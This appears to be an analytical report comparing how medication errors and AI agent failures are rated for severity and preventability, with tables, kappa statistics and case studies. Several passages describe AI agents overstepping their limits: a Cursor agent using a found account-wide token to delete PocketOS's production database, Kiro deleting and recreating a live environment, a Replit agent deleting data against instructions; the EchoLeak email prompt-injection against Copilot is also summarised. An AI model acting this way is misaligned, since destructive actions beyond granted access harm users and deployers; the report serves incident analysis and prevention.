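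Severity ratings can also depend on who does the coding. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, tested the scale that England and Wales used for national reporting. Ten doctors, ten nurses, ten pharmacists and ten pharmacy technicians at one hospital rated nine scenarios on two occasions. The mean score was 25 for technicians, 23.6 for nurses, and 19.4 for both doctors and pharmacists. If these are totals over the nine scenarios, as they appear to be, technicians rated each error about 0.6 of a level higher than doctors did. Individuals also changed their own ratings between the two occasions. Doctors were less likely than nurses or pharmacists to report the errors. If nurses took over reporting from doctors, a hospital's errors could therefore appear more frequent and more severe even if the errors themselves had not changed.

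Dean and Barber found no such effect of profession. The difference may come from the scales or the scenarios, and neither study is large enough to settle it.

The largest reliability study tested the Harm Scale of AHRQ, the US agency behind the Common Formats. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine clinicians trained on the scale and then rated the same 400 cases, 50 for each of eight kinds of event. Free-marginal kappa was 0.51 overall, and agreement on the severity of medication events was only fair. Raters agreed most about death and least about mild harm, which is unsurprising because rating harm as mild takes more judgement. Training does not seem to have removed the problem, and more experienced raters were not consistently more reliable. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and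 colleagues also found inconsistent scores when nurses at an American cancer centre rated ten scenarios on two versions of this scale.

### What the potassium panel disagreed about

These studies compare people who did the same task under the same conditions. A Finnish study instead compared experts with the staff who originally coded the reports. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, collected 440 potassium incidents from intensive care units over 11 years. Concentrated potassium can stop the heart, so hospitals especially want to rank these errors correctly. Seven experts rated 47 typical errors that head nurses had already classified.

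The seven experts reached consensus on 42 of the 47 errors, although the definition of consensus was lenient, and five of the 42 had the support of only four experts. The experts agreed with the head nurses on only 25 of the 47 errors (kappa = 0.34). Of the other 22, the experts rated 13 as more severe and six as less severe, and the head nurses had recorded the harm as unknown for three.

Part of this gap may come from the difference between actual and potential harm. Several levels on the experts' scale described what an error "may have" caused, while the head nurses recorded consequences for a particular patient. The breakdown by type of error fits this explanation, though there are too few cases to prove it. The two sides agreed on five of the six omitted doses but on only three of the 13 wrong concentrations, most of which involved a solution too strong for a small vein. Such a solution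 may damage the vein or may do nothing, so a coder who rates what happened to the patient can easily disagree with one who rates what the error could have caused.

The head nurses also seem to have missed some harm. They classified some reports as harmless even though staff had described consequences for patients. Kurttila and colleagues suggest that potassium errors may be more serious than the reports indicate. A severity code that one person enters and nobody checks is therefore weak evidence, even when an expert panel could have rated the same case consistently.

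### Why four judges are better than one

Dean and Barber calculated that at least four judges had to score each error for the reliability of the mean score to exceed 0.8. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between errors rather than from the judges.

Suppose that half of the variation in one judge's scores reflects real differences and the other half is the judge's own error. The reliability of a single judge is then 0.5. Averaging four judges leaves the real differences untouched, but their separate errors partly cancel, and the variation due to error falls to a quarter:

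reliability of the mean = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

The average score from *k* judges has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of a single judge. If *r* is 0.5, two judges would reach 0.67 and three would reach 0.75. The neonatal study cites a figure of 0.859 for five judges from Dean and Barber's work, which implies about 0.55 for one judge, 0.79 for three and 0.83 for four. These figures are consistent with Dean and Barber's minimum of four judges.

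The US Harm Scale also looks much better by this measure, with a projected reliability of 0.85 with more than two raters, compared with a kappa of 0.51. The two figures differ because kappa depends on whether two raters choose the same level, while this reliability mostly depends on whether the average rating puts cases in the right order. When cases run from no harm to death, raters can get the order nearly right and still often differ by one level. The order is enough for a company that wants to know which failures to investigate first, but a company that wants to publish the number of "serious" failures needs raters to agree on the levels.

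Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, rated the same eight kinds of event and found reliability much better with two raters than with one. They estimated that a single rater would miscategorise about 5% of reviews for severe harm.

The formula assumes that the judges err independently. If a case description leaves out that the patient had kidney disease, all four judges will make the same mistake, and averaging will not remove it. Discussion can also spread a mistake when a confident member persuades the others. The panel in the study of children's prescribing errors reduced this risk by having members review each case alone before they met. Averaging also treats the steps on the scale as equal. The individual scores should stay in the record because an average can hide disagreement, as when two scores of 0 and two of 10 have the same mean as four scores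 of 5.

### EchoLeak and the nine-second deletion

Medical scales can rank very different errors because the harm nearly always happens to one patient's body. AI agent failures are harder to rate because an agent can lose money, destroy data, expose private information or contribute to an injury, and one failure can affect thousands of people.

EchoLeak is an exploit that used a crafted email to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user did not have to click on anything in the email, although Copilot retrieved it only after the user had made a request. The research paper on the exploit called it "real-world", but Kumar and colleagues coded it as demonstrated harm because it had no documented victim.

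The share of records in their registry that involve realised rather than demonstrated harm, 38%, depends mainly on the mix of records the team collected. Realised harm appears in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in real use and safety failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 records of disclosed weaknesses and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents had become no safer.

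A case with no documented victim may also have had a victim nobody recorded. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but someone who steals data through an email has good reason to hide the theft. A coder should be able to distinguish a case in which somebody checked and found no harm from one in which nobody knows whether there was any.

In the other case, the harm was obvious within hours. In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS in about nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that car rental firms use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway hosted the database. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine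 that gave it power over the whole account. The agent used the token to send a delete command, which took effect at once, and the backups seemed to vanish too. The same deletion made through Railway's dashboard could have been undone within 48 hours.

The severity rating for this incident depends on when someone codes it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the loss of months of data and a 30-hour outage. Then, on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). The recovery presumably came from the offsite copies Railway keeps in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is also dated 27 April but lists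 "significant data loss" without mentioning a recovery. A researcher who used only that entry would code a permanent loss. Coders should therefore date every rating of actual severity and revisit it once the outcome is clear.

Luck affects the severity of agent failures as much as it affects the severity of medication errors. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, so it is not certain that this was an agent failure. If it was, one company got its work back and the other did not mainly because of the state of a backup, which had nothing to do with how either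 agent behaved.

### Existing scales, tried on both cases

Several organisations have built severity scales for AI incidents, and they differ on whether a near miss counts as harm.

An early version of the CSET taxonomy in the AI Incident Database has five severity levels, from negligible to critical. Its definitions cover harm that "occurred or nearly occurred", so an injury gets the same code whether it happened or was narrowly avoided. CSET's later framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm*, left severity and the spread of harm to future versions.

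The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) grades actual and potential harm separately. Actual harm is graded as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or a serious hazard. But an event that did some harm and could easily have done far more is graded only as an incident, and the grade does not show how severe it could have been.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* is more detailed. A language model rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories of harm, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss. MIT based the scale on CSET's work and added quantified criteria, which should make the levels easier to apply. Rating each kind of harm separately is the right approach for agents. However, MIT also gives each incident an overall rating equal to its highest rating in any category, so one mistaken 4 is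 enough to make a trivial incident look severe.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates weaknesses in agents, not events. The security company Spektion explains that AIVSS starts with a weakness's score on CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 scale for software flaws, then adjusts it for ten factors that can make an agent more dangerous. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a summary of version 0.8 from March 2026, gives the agent's autonomy and the range of its tools as examples. OWASP's document cautions about ordinal and interval scales. Ratings like these put weaknesses in order, but the distance from 4 to 6 need not equal the distance from 6 to 8, so an average of them may mean little.

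The table shows how each scheme would probably code the two cases. Only the OECD's code for PocketOS and the registry's code for EchoLeak are published.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Early CSET scale | Could be as high as a real leak, if a coder thinks harm nearly occurred | Moderate, for material financial or property harm |
| OECD | Hazard or serious hazard | Incident |
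| MIT tracker | Low, because no harm was reported | Rated for financial loss and property damage |
| AIVSS | A score for the flaw | Probably none, because it needs a published flaw with a CVSS score |
| Agent Incident Registry | Demonstrated | Realised |

AIVSS would probably not apply because the delete command worked as Railway had designed it at the time. A company that ranked its risks only by AIVSS could therefore spend heavily on EchoLeak, which has no known victim, and overlook the access token that led to a 30-hour outage. If the company looked only at realised harm, it would leave a vulnerability like EchoLeak open until somebody exploited it.

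### Does the A to I index transfer?

The medical index is attractive for coding agent failures because it is short, its questions are mostly factual, and it covers near misses. The table translates it for agents as literally as possible.

| Letter | Equivalent for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause a failure | A token for the whole account is stored where an agent can find it |
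| B | The failure does not take effect | An engineer refuses to approve a delete command |
| C | It takes effect but does no harm | The agent deletes an unused copy |
| D | Someone has to check for harm or step in to prevent it | An engineer restores the database before any customer needs it |
| E | Temporary harm that needs repair | The PocketOS outage, once the data was back |
| F | Temporary harm with a long recovery | An outage of several weeks |
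| G | Permanent harm | The PocketOS deletion as first reported |
| H | An intervention to sustain life | No clear equivalent, except for injuries |
| I | Death | An agent's wrong advice contributes to a death |

The first four letters transfer well because they describe how far a failure got before something stopped it, which applies to a delete command as much as to a dose. EchoLeak, for example, would be coded A.

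The other letters work much less well. E and F differ by whether the patient needed a hospital stay. Software has no natural equivalent, so somebody would have to choose a number of hours or days. Permanence is also a poor measure of severity for data. Nobody can make leaked information private again, so the leak of a single email address would be a G, while an outage that stopped many car rental firms from working would be an E. If the journalist got a refund, the $31 that Operator spent on eggs would also be an E.

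The index also doesn't record how many people were affected. A failure in which ten thousand people each lose an hour's work would get the same letter as one in which a single person does.

A better approach is to keep the question behind A to D and replace the remaining letters with a separate entry for each kind of harm. Each entry would record how much harm there was, how many people it affected, and whether anyone could reverse it. For physical injuries, coders can use E to I unchanged, with one letter for each person hurt. The table applies this approach to the two cases.

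| Entry | EchoLeak | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| How far it got | Demonstrated, with no real work affected | Took effect |
| Kind of actual harm | None documented | Economic and reputational |
| Amount | None documented | A 30-hour outage; cost unknown |
| People affected | None known | PocketOS, its customers and probably theirs; number unknown |
| Reversed? | Does not apply | Data recovered; lost working time not |
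| Potential severity | Rate as a weakness, for example with AIVSS | Permanent loss of months of customer records |
| Outcome known as of | September 2026 | 27 April 2026 |

The potential severity of the deletion depends on which safeguards the coder assumes will fail. HAMEC's rule is to assume nobody catches the error. A similar rule for agents would be to assume the action takes full effect, and to count only recovery methods the deployer had already tested. PocketOS does not seem to have known it could rely on Railway's disaster copies, since Tom's Hardware reports that early contact with Railway had suggested the data was beyond recovery. Under this rule, the coder rates the deletion as a permanent loss. A firm that had practised restoring its database from a separate copy would get a lower rating for the same command.

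EchoLeak has no such rating because there is no single event to rate. A coder could imagine one attacker and one mailbox, or every organisation that used Copilot, and the rating would depend almost entirely on that choice. HAMEC avoids this problem because coders use it to rate one error affecting one patient. Coders should likewise rate potential severity only for something an agent did in real work, and use the scales for weaknesses to rate exploits like EchoLeak.

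Many of the entries would be "unknown" at first, as most financial losses were in the Agent Incident Registry. But a later coder who sees "unknown" next to "cost" would at least know what to ask PocketOS, whereas a single letter E would not show that anything was missing.

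## How should preventability be coded?

A severity code records how much harm a failure caused, but not whether anyone could have prevented it. A patient with no history of allergy may die from correctly prescribed penicillin, and the hospital would have nothing to correct. Coders need a separate field for preventability, which none of the schemes for agent failures appears to have. Medical researchers have been developing instruments for judging preventability since at least 1990, but reviewers who use them still often disagree.

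### Three questions in one word

Part of the trouble is that a reviewer who calls an event preventable may be answering any of these questions:

- Did somebody breach a standard?
- Would a known measure have stopped the event?
- Who could have applied that measure?

In the invented insulin case, the doctor breached a standard only if the hospital had banned the abbreviation "U". A pharmacist's check of every handwritten insulin order would probably have stopped the overdose, whether or not a rule required it. But only the hospital could have arranged that check, so a reviewer thinking about the doctor and nurse might overlook it. If a doctor forgets to order a required blood test that would have come back normal, the doctor has broken a rule, but ordering the test would not have prevented the patient's harm.

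Even the question of whether measures could have prevented an error depends on context. In their guideline *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state whether they mean preventable in theory, under ideal conditions or in the actual context. A second nurse could have checked the insulin dose under ideal conditions, but perhaps not on an evening when one nurse was covering two wards. Griffey and colleagues add that preventability changes as technology and care improve. For this reason, the Global Trigger Tool, a widely used method of finding adverse events in patients' records, does not include preventability.

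Definitions can also be circular. NCC MERP defines a medication error as a preventable event. Ayani, Sakuma and colleagues (2016), in *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, treat an adverse drug event as non-preventable if no medication error occurred. A coder who combined the two rules would need to know whether an event was preventable to decide whether it was an error, and vice versa. A form for agents would have the same problem if it defined "agent error" as an avoidable failure and "avoidable" as due to agent error. The coder can avoid this only by tying one of the terms to something else, such as a written instruction that the agent broke or a specific measure that would have stopped the failure.

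### Checklists and definitions

The best-known checklist is by Schumock and Thornton (1992). Griffey and colleagues reproduce its seven questions, here in paraphrase:

1. Was the drug unsuitable for the patient's condition?
2. Was the dose, route or frequency unsuitable for the patient's age, weight or disease?
3. Did staff omit necessary monitoring or laboratory tests?
4. Did the patient have a history of allergy or earlier reactions to the drug?
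5. Did a drug interaction play a part?
6. Did a test show a toxic level of the drug in the blood?
7. Did the patient fail to take the drug as directed?

A yes to any question suggests that the reaction was preventable. The insulin overdose gets a yes on the question about dose. The checklist is quick to use, but not every item on it is a breach of good practice. A toxic blood level, for example, can follow a correct dose if the patient's kidneys suddenly fail. The checklist also has no question about what would have prevented the harm.

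Other instruments only define preventability, and the reviewer judges whether an event meets the definition. Under a best-practice definition, which goes back to work by Hallas and colleagues in 1990, an event is preventable if good medical practice would have avoided it. Under an error-based definition from Health Canada, the country's drug regulator, an event is preventable if it involved a medication error or a risk factor that somebody could have changed but did not.

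The World Health Organization backs a longer checklist, the P method (P for preventability), which regulators can apply to the reports they receive about drug reactions. *Preventable Cases of Oral Anticoagulant-Induced Bleeding* describes it as three steps:

1. Establish that the drug plausibly caused the reaction.
2. Work out the mechanism: whether the reaction depended on the dose, the timing or the patient's susceptibility.
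3. Go through 20 criteria and look for a yes among those that are critical for that mechanism.

The second step improves on Schumock and Thornton's list. Giving a patient two similar drugs at once could explain an overdose but not an allergic reaction, so an assessor investigating an allergy would mark duplication "not applicable". The quality of the drug and the patient's own behaviour apply whatever the mechanism. In the insulin case, the mechanism is the dose and the answer to the critical criterion "incorrect dose" is yes, so the event is preventable.

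The P method also has a third verdict, "not assessable", besides "preventable" and "non-preventable". It applies, for example, when a patient reacts badly to penicillin and nobody documented whether they had an earlier allergy. Many agent failures have equally incomplete records, and a coder with only two options would have to guess. Some investigators, however, consider the method too much work.

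Iran's drug regulator adopted the method in 2015. *Medication Errors Associated With Adverse Drug Reactions in Iran (2015-2017)* (Karimian, Kheirandish and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator classed 1,231 of 17,988 reactions as preventable, or about 7%. During the first year, staff found reactions they considered preventable but that fitted none of the 20 criteria. They added a criterion, "wrong drug", which accounted for 20% of the preventable reactions the following year. In these cases, staff evidently judged preventability first and looked for a matching criterion afterwards.

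Karimian and colleagues also had a second reviewer reassess a tenth of the reactions judged preventable, with 98.4% agreement. Because the sample included only those reactions, the check could not reveal any preventable reactions that the first reviewers had missed among the other 16,757.

### Two clinicians, three instruments

The Canadian study *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the choice of instrument matters. A pharmacist and a physician reviewed the records of 1,356 adverse drug events. Each clinician rated every event with the best-practice definition, the error-based definition and a version of Schumock and Thornton's checklist that the team had expanded to 18 questions. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. In the table, the percentages come from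 the consensus ratings and the kappas from the clinicians' separate ratings.

| | Best practice | Error-based | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably preventable | 64.1% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
| Definitely preventable | 6.4% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| Kappa, preventable or not | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Kappa, definitely or probably | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The clinicians agreed with one another no better when they used the checklist's explicit questions than when they used a one-sentence definition. Yet judgments of whether an event was preventable matched closely from one instrument to another, with kappas from 0.88 to 0.99.

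If each clinician called about 64% of events preventable, a kappa of 0.53 means that they disagreed on about 22% of events, or nearly 300. The choice of instrument mattered less than the choice of clinician. By the same arithmetic, switching from the best-practice definition to the error-based one changed only about six of the consensus ratings, and switching to the checklist changed about 70.

Agreement between the three instruments would presumably have been lower if a separate team had used each one. The same pair of clinicians used all three, and the instruments were compared only after discussion. Once the pair had agreed that an overdose was preventable under one definition, they were unlikely to change their minds under the next.

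The instrument did, however, affect how often the clinicians used the label "definitely preventable". They applied it to 87 events under the best-practice definition and 613 under the checklist, because a yes to certain checklist questions produced that rating automatically. For example, when patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, arrived with abnormal clotting results, the events counted as definitely preventable under the checklist, even if the reviewers thought that another illness might have caused the change unpredictably. Woo and colleagues recommend merging "definitely" and "probably". Kunac and colleagues similarly got better agreement on seriousness from a two-way choice.

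Researchers also sat in on the reviews and found that reviewers often disagreed about whether responsibility lay with a patient who had not taken a drug as directed, with the prescriber, or with poor communication between parts of the health system. Reviewers also had different ideas of best practice, and sometimes lacked test results from other institutions. Some of the disagreement was therefore about who should have acted, and a single "preventable" box does not record that.

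Agreement was no better in other studies. In Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers reassessed the records of 50 patients who had died. Kappa between the first and second assessments was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred, but 0.32 for whether it was potentially preventable. When the same reviewer did both assessments, kappa for preventability was 0.64. Individual reviewers therefore seem to apply fairly stable standards that differ from their colleagues'.

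Discussion improves agreement between raters a little. *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008) found a kappa of 0.36 among ten individual raters judging preventable harm, and 0.47 between two consensus verdicts. Rewording the scale does not reliably improve agreement. In preliminary work for the *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, pairs of assessors using Hallas's scale had kappas between 0.21 and 0.36. With a modified version of the scale, kappas fell to between 0.06 and 0.16.

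### Why did reviewers in Japan agree?

By contrast, Ayani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.95 for preventability. Their study was part of the Japan Adverse Drug Events (JADE) Study and covered 448 admissions to psychiatric units. Six physicians reviewed the charts, found 955 adverse drug events, and classed 166 of them as preventable.

The six reviewers had several advantages over the Canadian reviewers. All had classified adverse drug events in earlier research, and they followed an established protocol. Their patients were in hospital throughout, so the reviewers could consult electronic records, laboratory results, incident reports and queries about prescriptions. Many of the Canadian events had begun at home, where no medical records were being kept.

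But the same physicians, with the same charts, had a kappa of only 0.43 for severity, so experience and good records cannot fully explain their agreement on preventability. The definition of preventability probably explains much of the rest. In Ayani and colleagues' example, a rash from lamotrigine, a mood stabiliser, is preventable if the patient has had such a rash from it before, and non-preventable otherwise. A reviewer can decide by looking up one fact, without imagining how the treatment might have gone.

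This high agreement comes with a narrower meaning of "preventable". All 166 preventable events came from medication errors, so the 17% figure is the share of harm that followed an error. It cannot be compared with the Canadian 64%, which included harm that changing some other risk factor might have prevented. A coder of agent failures could get similarly high agreement by asking only whether the agent broke an explicit instruction. The Replit deletion would count as preventable, because the founder had told the agent to change nothing. The loss of the family photographs might not count if the user had only asked Claude Cowork to tidy the desktop, even though a backup would have saved them.

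### Hindsight

Reviewers nearly always know how a case ended, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Woo and colleagues give the example of a drug interaction that is usually harmless. Their checklist treats the interaction as grounds for rating the harm "probably preventable", but a reviewer sees it only when a patient has been harmed. To prevent that harm, doctors might have had to avoid the combination in many other patients who took it safely.

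*Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) shows how much the wording of the question can matter. Fourteen doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by optimal care, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But after allowing for the patients' prognosis and the spread of the doctors' ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with optimal care. Most of the "preventable" deaths were apparently ones that better care would have postponed only briefly, or that only some reviewers considered preventable.

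According to Griffey and colleagues, some researchers consider omissions especially prone to hindsight bias. This is a concern for coding agent failures because most of the obvious remedies are things somebody left out, such as a backup, an approval step or a tighter permission. After an agent deletes data, the missing backup looks like negligence, but the coder does not see the many other safeguards that the company also lacked and never needed.

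One precaution is to show coders the record only up to the decisive action and ask which steps they would have stopped and why. If they would have let the agent continue, the failure was less foreseeable than it seems afterwards. Doing this for every case would take too long, but a company could do it for a sample and measure how much the answers change once coders learn the outcome.

### Coding a measure instead of an event

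These problems suggest that coders who label an event "preventable" should name a measure that might have prevented it. For each measure, they can record who could have applied it, whether it was available at the time, whether any rule required it, and whether it would have worked. If one reviewer blames the user and another blames the company, they can then fill in separate rows, and both may be right.

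Coders could mark the effect of a measure as *known*, *suspected* or *unknown*, as they do for causes. These marks avoid the distinction between "definitely" and "probably" that Canadian clinicians could not make consistently, because "known" would require evidence, not just confidence. If nobody can think of a measure, the coder should enter "none identified" with the date, since somebody may invent one later. At least two people, preferably with different backgrounds, should judge each case separately before they discuss it, as Woo and colleagues recommend for clinicians.

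### Testing a measure by replay

In medicine, reviewers who judge that a measure would have worked nearly always have to imagine its effect. When an AI agent fails, investigators can test a measure by adding it and replaying the task. Replay can also help to confirm the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues observe that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations, and in a replay the added measure would be the only part of the configuration that changes.

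Suppose investigators restart an agent 200 times from just before it deleted a database, and it deletes the database in 40 of the runs. They then add a control that makes the agent list everything a command will remove before it runs the command. In another 200 runs, it deletes the database twice. The control has cut the rate from 20% to 1%:

share of deletions prevented = (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.20 = 0.95

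If the control never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened, there is roughly a 95% chance that it would have prevented the original deletion. A panel of clinicians cannot give a comparable probability for an overdose.

The first obstacle is randomness. A model can respond differently each time, and some failures are rare even from the same starting point. If the agent deletes the database only once in 1,000 runs, there is about an 80% chance that 200 runs without the control will show no deletion. The investigators would then have nothing to compare, and might need many thousands of runs.

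The provider may also have retired the version of the model that failed. A replay with the successor can show whether the successor needs the control, but not what the old version would have done. To run a replay, investigators also have to restore more than the conversation, including the files, the permissions, any stored memory and the tool versions, and the logs may be gone within weeks.

Investigators cannot let an agent repeatedly delete a customer's database in a live environment, so they have to feed it recorded responses from its tools or build a simulation. Recorded responses work only as long as the agent does what it did originally. A control is meant to make the agent do something else, and once it does, investigators need a simulation, and the result depends on how realistic that simulation is.

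Controls that involve people are even harder to assess. A replay can show that the agent would have stopped and asked for approval, but not whether a busy engineer would have read the request or clicked "yes" without reading it.

Some controls hardly need a replay. If a database account has no permission to delete anything, trying one command can confirm that the deletion would have failed. But the agent might have found another way, as the Cursor agent at PocketOS did with the access token. A replay could help show how often agents look for a way around a refusal.

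### Who could have prevented the Kiro outage?

The published accounts of the Kiro outage agree on most events but disagree about the blame. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times investigation that cited four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to the 13-hour outage.

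An AWS spokesperson confirmed a December outage to Reuters and said it affected a single service. Amazon says the outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off for production changes, which suggests that the agent got around a working control. But The Decoder reports that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required. On that evidence, a coder should record that the control did not apply, not that the agent defeated it. That coding points to whoever set up the access, whereas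 a defeated control would point first to the agent's developer.

Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the user's employer. The roles are still worth separating, since at most companies they would belong to different organisations.

| Who | Measure | Available then? | Would it have stopped the outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make Kiro ask before it deletes an environment, whatever its other settings | Technically feasible; unknown whether Kiro offered it | Suspected: the engineer could still have approved |
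| Deployer | Give the agent a role that cannot delete production systems | Yes | Known, for the route the agent took |
| Deployer | Require a second person's approval for the agent's changes | Yes, as the normal rule | Suspected: the second person could have approved too |
| User | Review the plan before letting Kiro carry it out | Unknown what the engineer saw | Suspected, if the plan mentioned the deletion |

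The developer's row is the hardest to fill in. Amazon told The Decoder that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". Kiro's 2026 documentation describes a narrower safeguard, in which the default Autopilot mode carries out multiple steps without approval but still needs it for commands it does not recognise. The documentation may describe a later version than the one the engineers used. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* explains that newer versions let users write precise rules about what the agent may do, instead of relying on a list of trusted commands matched by how they begin. A coder should check when Kiro introduced those rules before counting them as a measure that was available in December.

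The engineer's responsibility is also less clear than "user error" suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the engineer did not know this, they may have had little reason to watch the agent closely.

The case against the deployer is the strongest, and Amazon's own account supports it. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That may well be true, but a role with narrower permissions would have stopped a person as well as an agent. Amazon and its critics can therefore agree that better access controls would have prevented the outage, even if they disagree about whether AI caused it.

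Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This shows that the measure was feasible, but not that a reviewer would have rejected Kiro's plan. GeekWire reports that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but this is weak evidence that they were foreseeable, because the employee said it afterwards. A written warning from before December would be much stronger evidence.

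Amazon described a later incident in its retail business differently, writing that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". This description includes both a user's mistake and a deployer's missing safeguard, which a coder could enter in separate rows. The Kiro outage seems to call for the same two entries.

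## Do coders of agent failures agree, and can language models do the coding?

Separate entries for the engineer and for whoever set up Kiro's access are useful only if another coder reading the same accounts would make the same entries. Nobody appears to have tested whether coders agree on the preventability of agent failures. Several teams have tested whether they agree on the type or cause of a failure, and most report high agreement.

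### The published figures

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had eight agents each attempt the same 100 research projects, from first idea to written report, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied AI agents that discuss a patient's case as a team of specialists would, and identified ten ways the discussion can fail. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes; 36 were public incidents and 14 were composites of anonymised company cases. The table also covers three other teams, one of which reported no figure.

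| Study | Who coded | What they coded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two of the authors, after more than sixteen rounds of revision | 139 incidents | 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the failure mode |
| Barke and colleagues | Three annotators | 30 traces | 0.89 on average |
| Fei and colleagues | Three experts, in the fifth round of revision | 50 traces | 0.85 |
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Two clinical experts | 360 logs | 0.76 |
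| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Three medical experts | 400 cases | 0.63 |
| Bajaj | The author and one outside engineer | 20 incidents | 1.00 |
| Kumar and colleagues | One curator, then a reviewer who could see the curator's labels | 487 records | Not reported |

Most of these figures are higher than the medical ones. Reviewers who judge whether drug harm was preventable often reach a kappa of about 0.5 or less, and the best-known test of NCC MERP's severity index found a kappa of 0.61. Agent failures are probably not that much easier to code, since people have been sorting them for only a few years.

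Some of the figures also depend on very few cases. Only 38 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected have the code "limited visibility", so a random sample of 139 would include about eight. If each coder had marked eight incidents and they had seven in common, kappa for that code would be 0.87. With six in common, it would be 0.73. The two coders then divided the other 556 incidents between them, so the published counts come mostly from incidents that only one person coded.

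### Agreement among the people who wrote the rules

The two people who coded those 139 incidents had also written the definitions. They recoded the same 200 incidents after every revision, so by the end each must have known how the other would treat a borderline case. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop, and it finishes deleting a folder two seconds later. The code could be "no timely intervention", because there was hardly any time, or "intervention or handoff failure", because the command to stop did not work. The codebook has criteria for separating neighbouring modes, which the people who defined these two hardly need to look up, but an outside coder has only those criteria. When air traffic controllers and human factors specialists learned HFACS from a workbook, they agreed on the category of a cause only about a third of the time.

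Fei and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.85 by having three experts label a sample of runs, refine the categories and repeat the exercise until they reached consensus. This procedure will nearly always end with high agreement. If the experts labelled the same 50 runs in every round, as the description suggests, they had also discussed most of the difficult cases before the final round.

Barke and colleagues measured agreement on traces from the three settings they had used to develop their categories. They later applied the finished categories to 45 new traces, 35 of them from the collection behind MAST, the scheme for multi-agent systems. This was a sensible check that the categories covered other settings, but they report no separate agreement figure for the new traces.

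*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) is a study of how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them. Agreement among its human coders, measured by alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.46 before adjudication and 0.79 after. The author concedes that the higher figure largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings.

Better rules do improve agreement, though. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people classified a set of texts, then did it again with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain may come from practice, since they coded the same texts twice, but its size suggests that the written rules matter a great deal.

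The clinicians' figures are probably a better guide to how well outsiders would agree. Zhu and colleagues wrote their codebook from 720 logs, then gave 360 others to two independent clinical experts, who did not see each other's codes. The two experts' kappa was 0.76, and three experts in the second test reached 0.63. Both are respectable for judgments such as whether an agent had used specialist knowledge, but well below 0.89.

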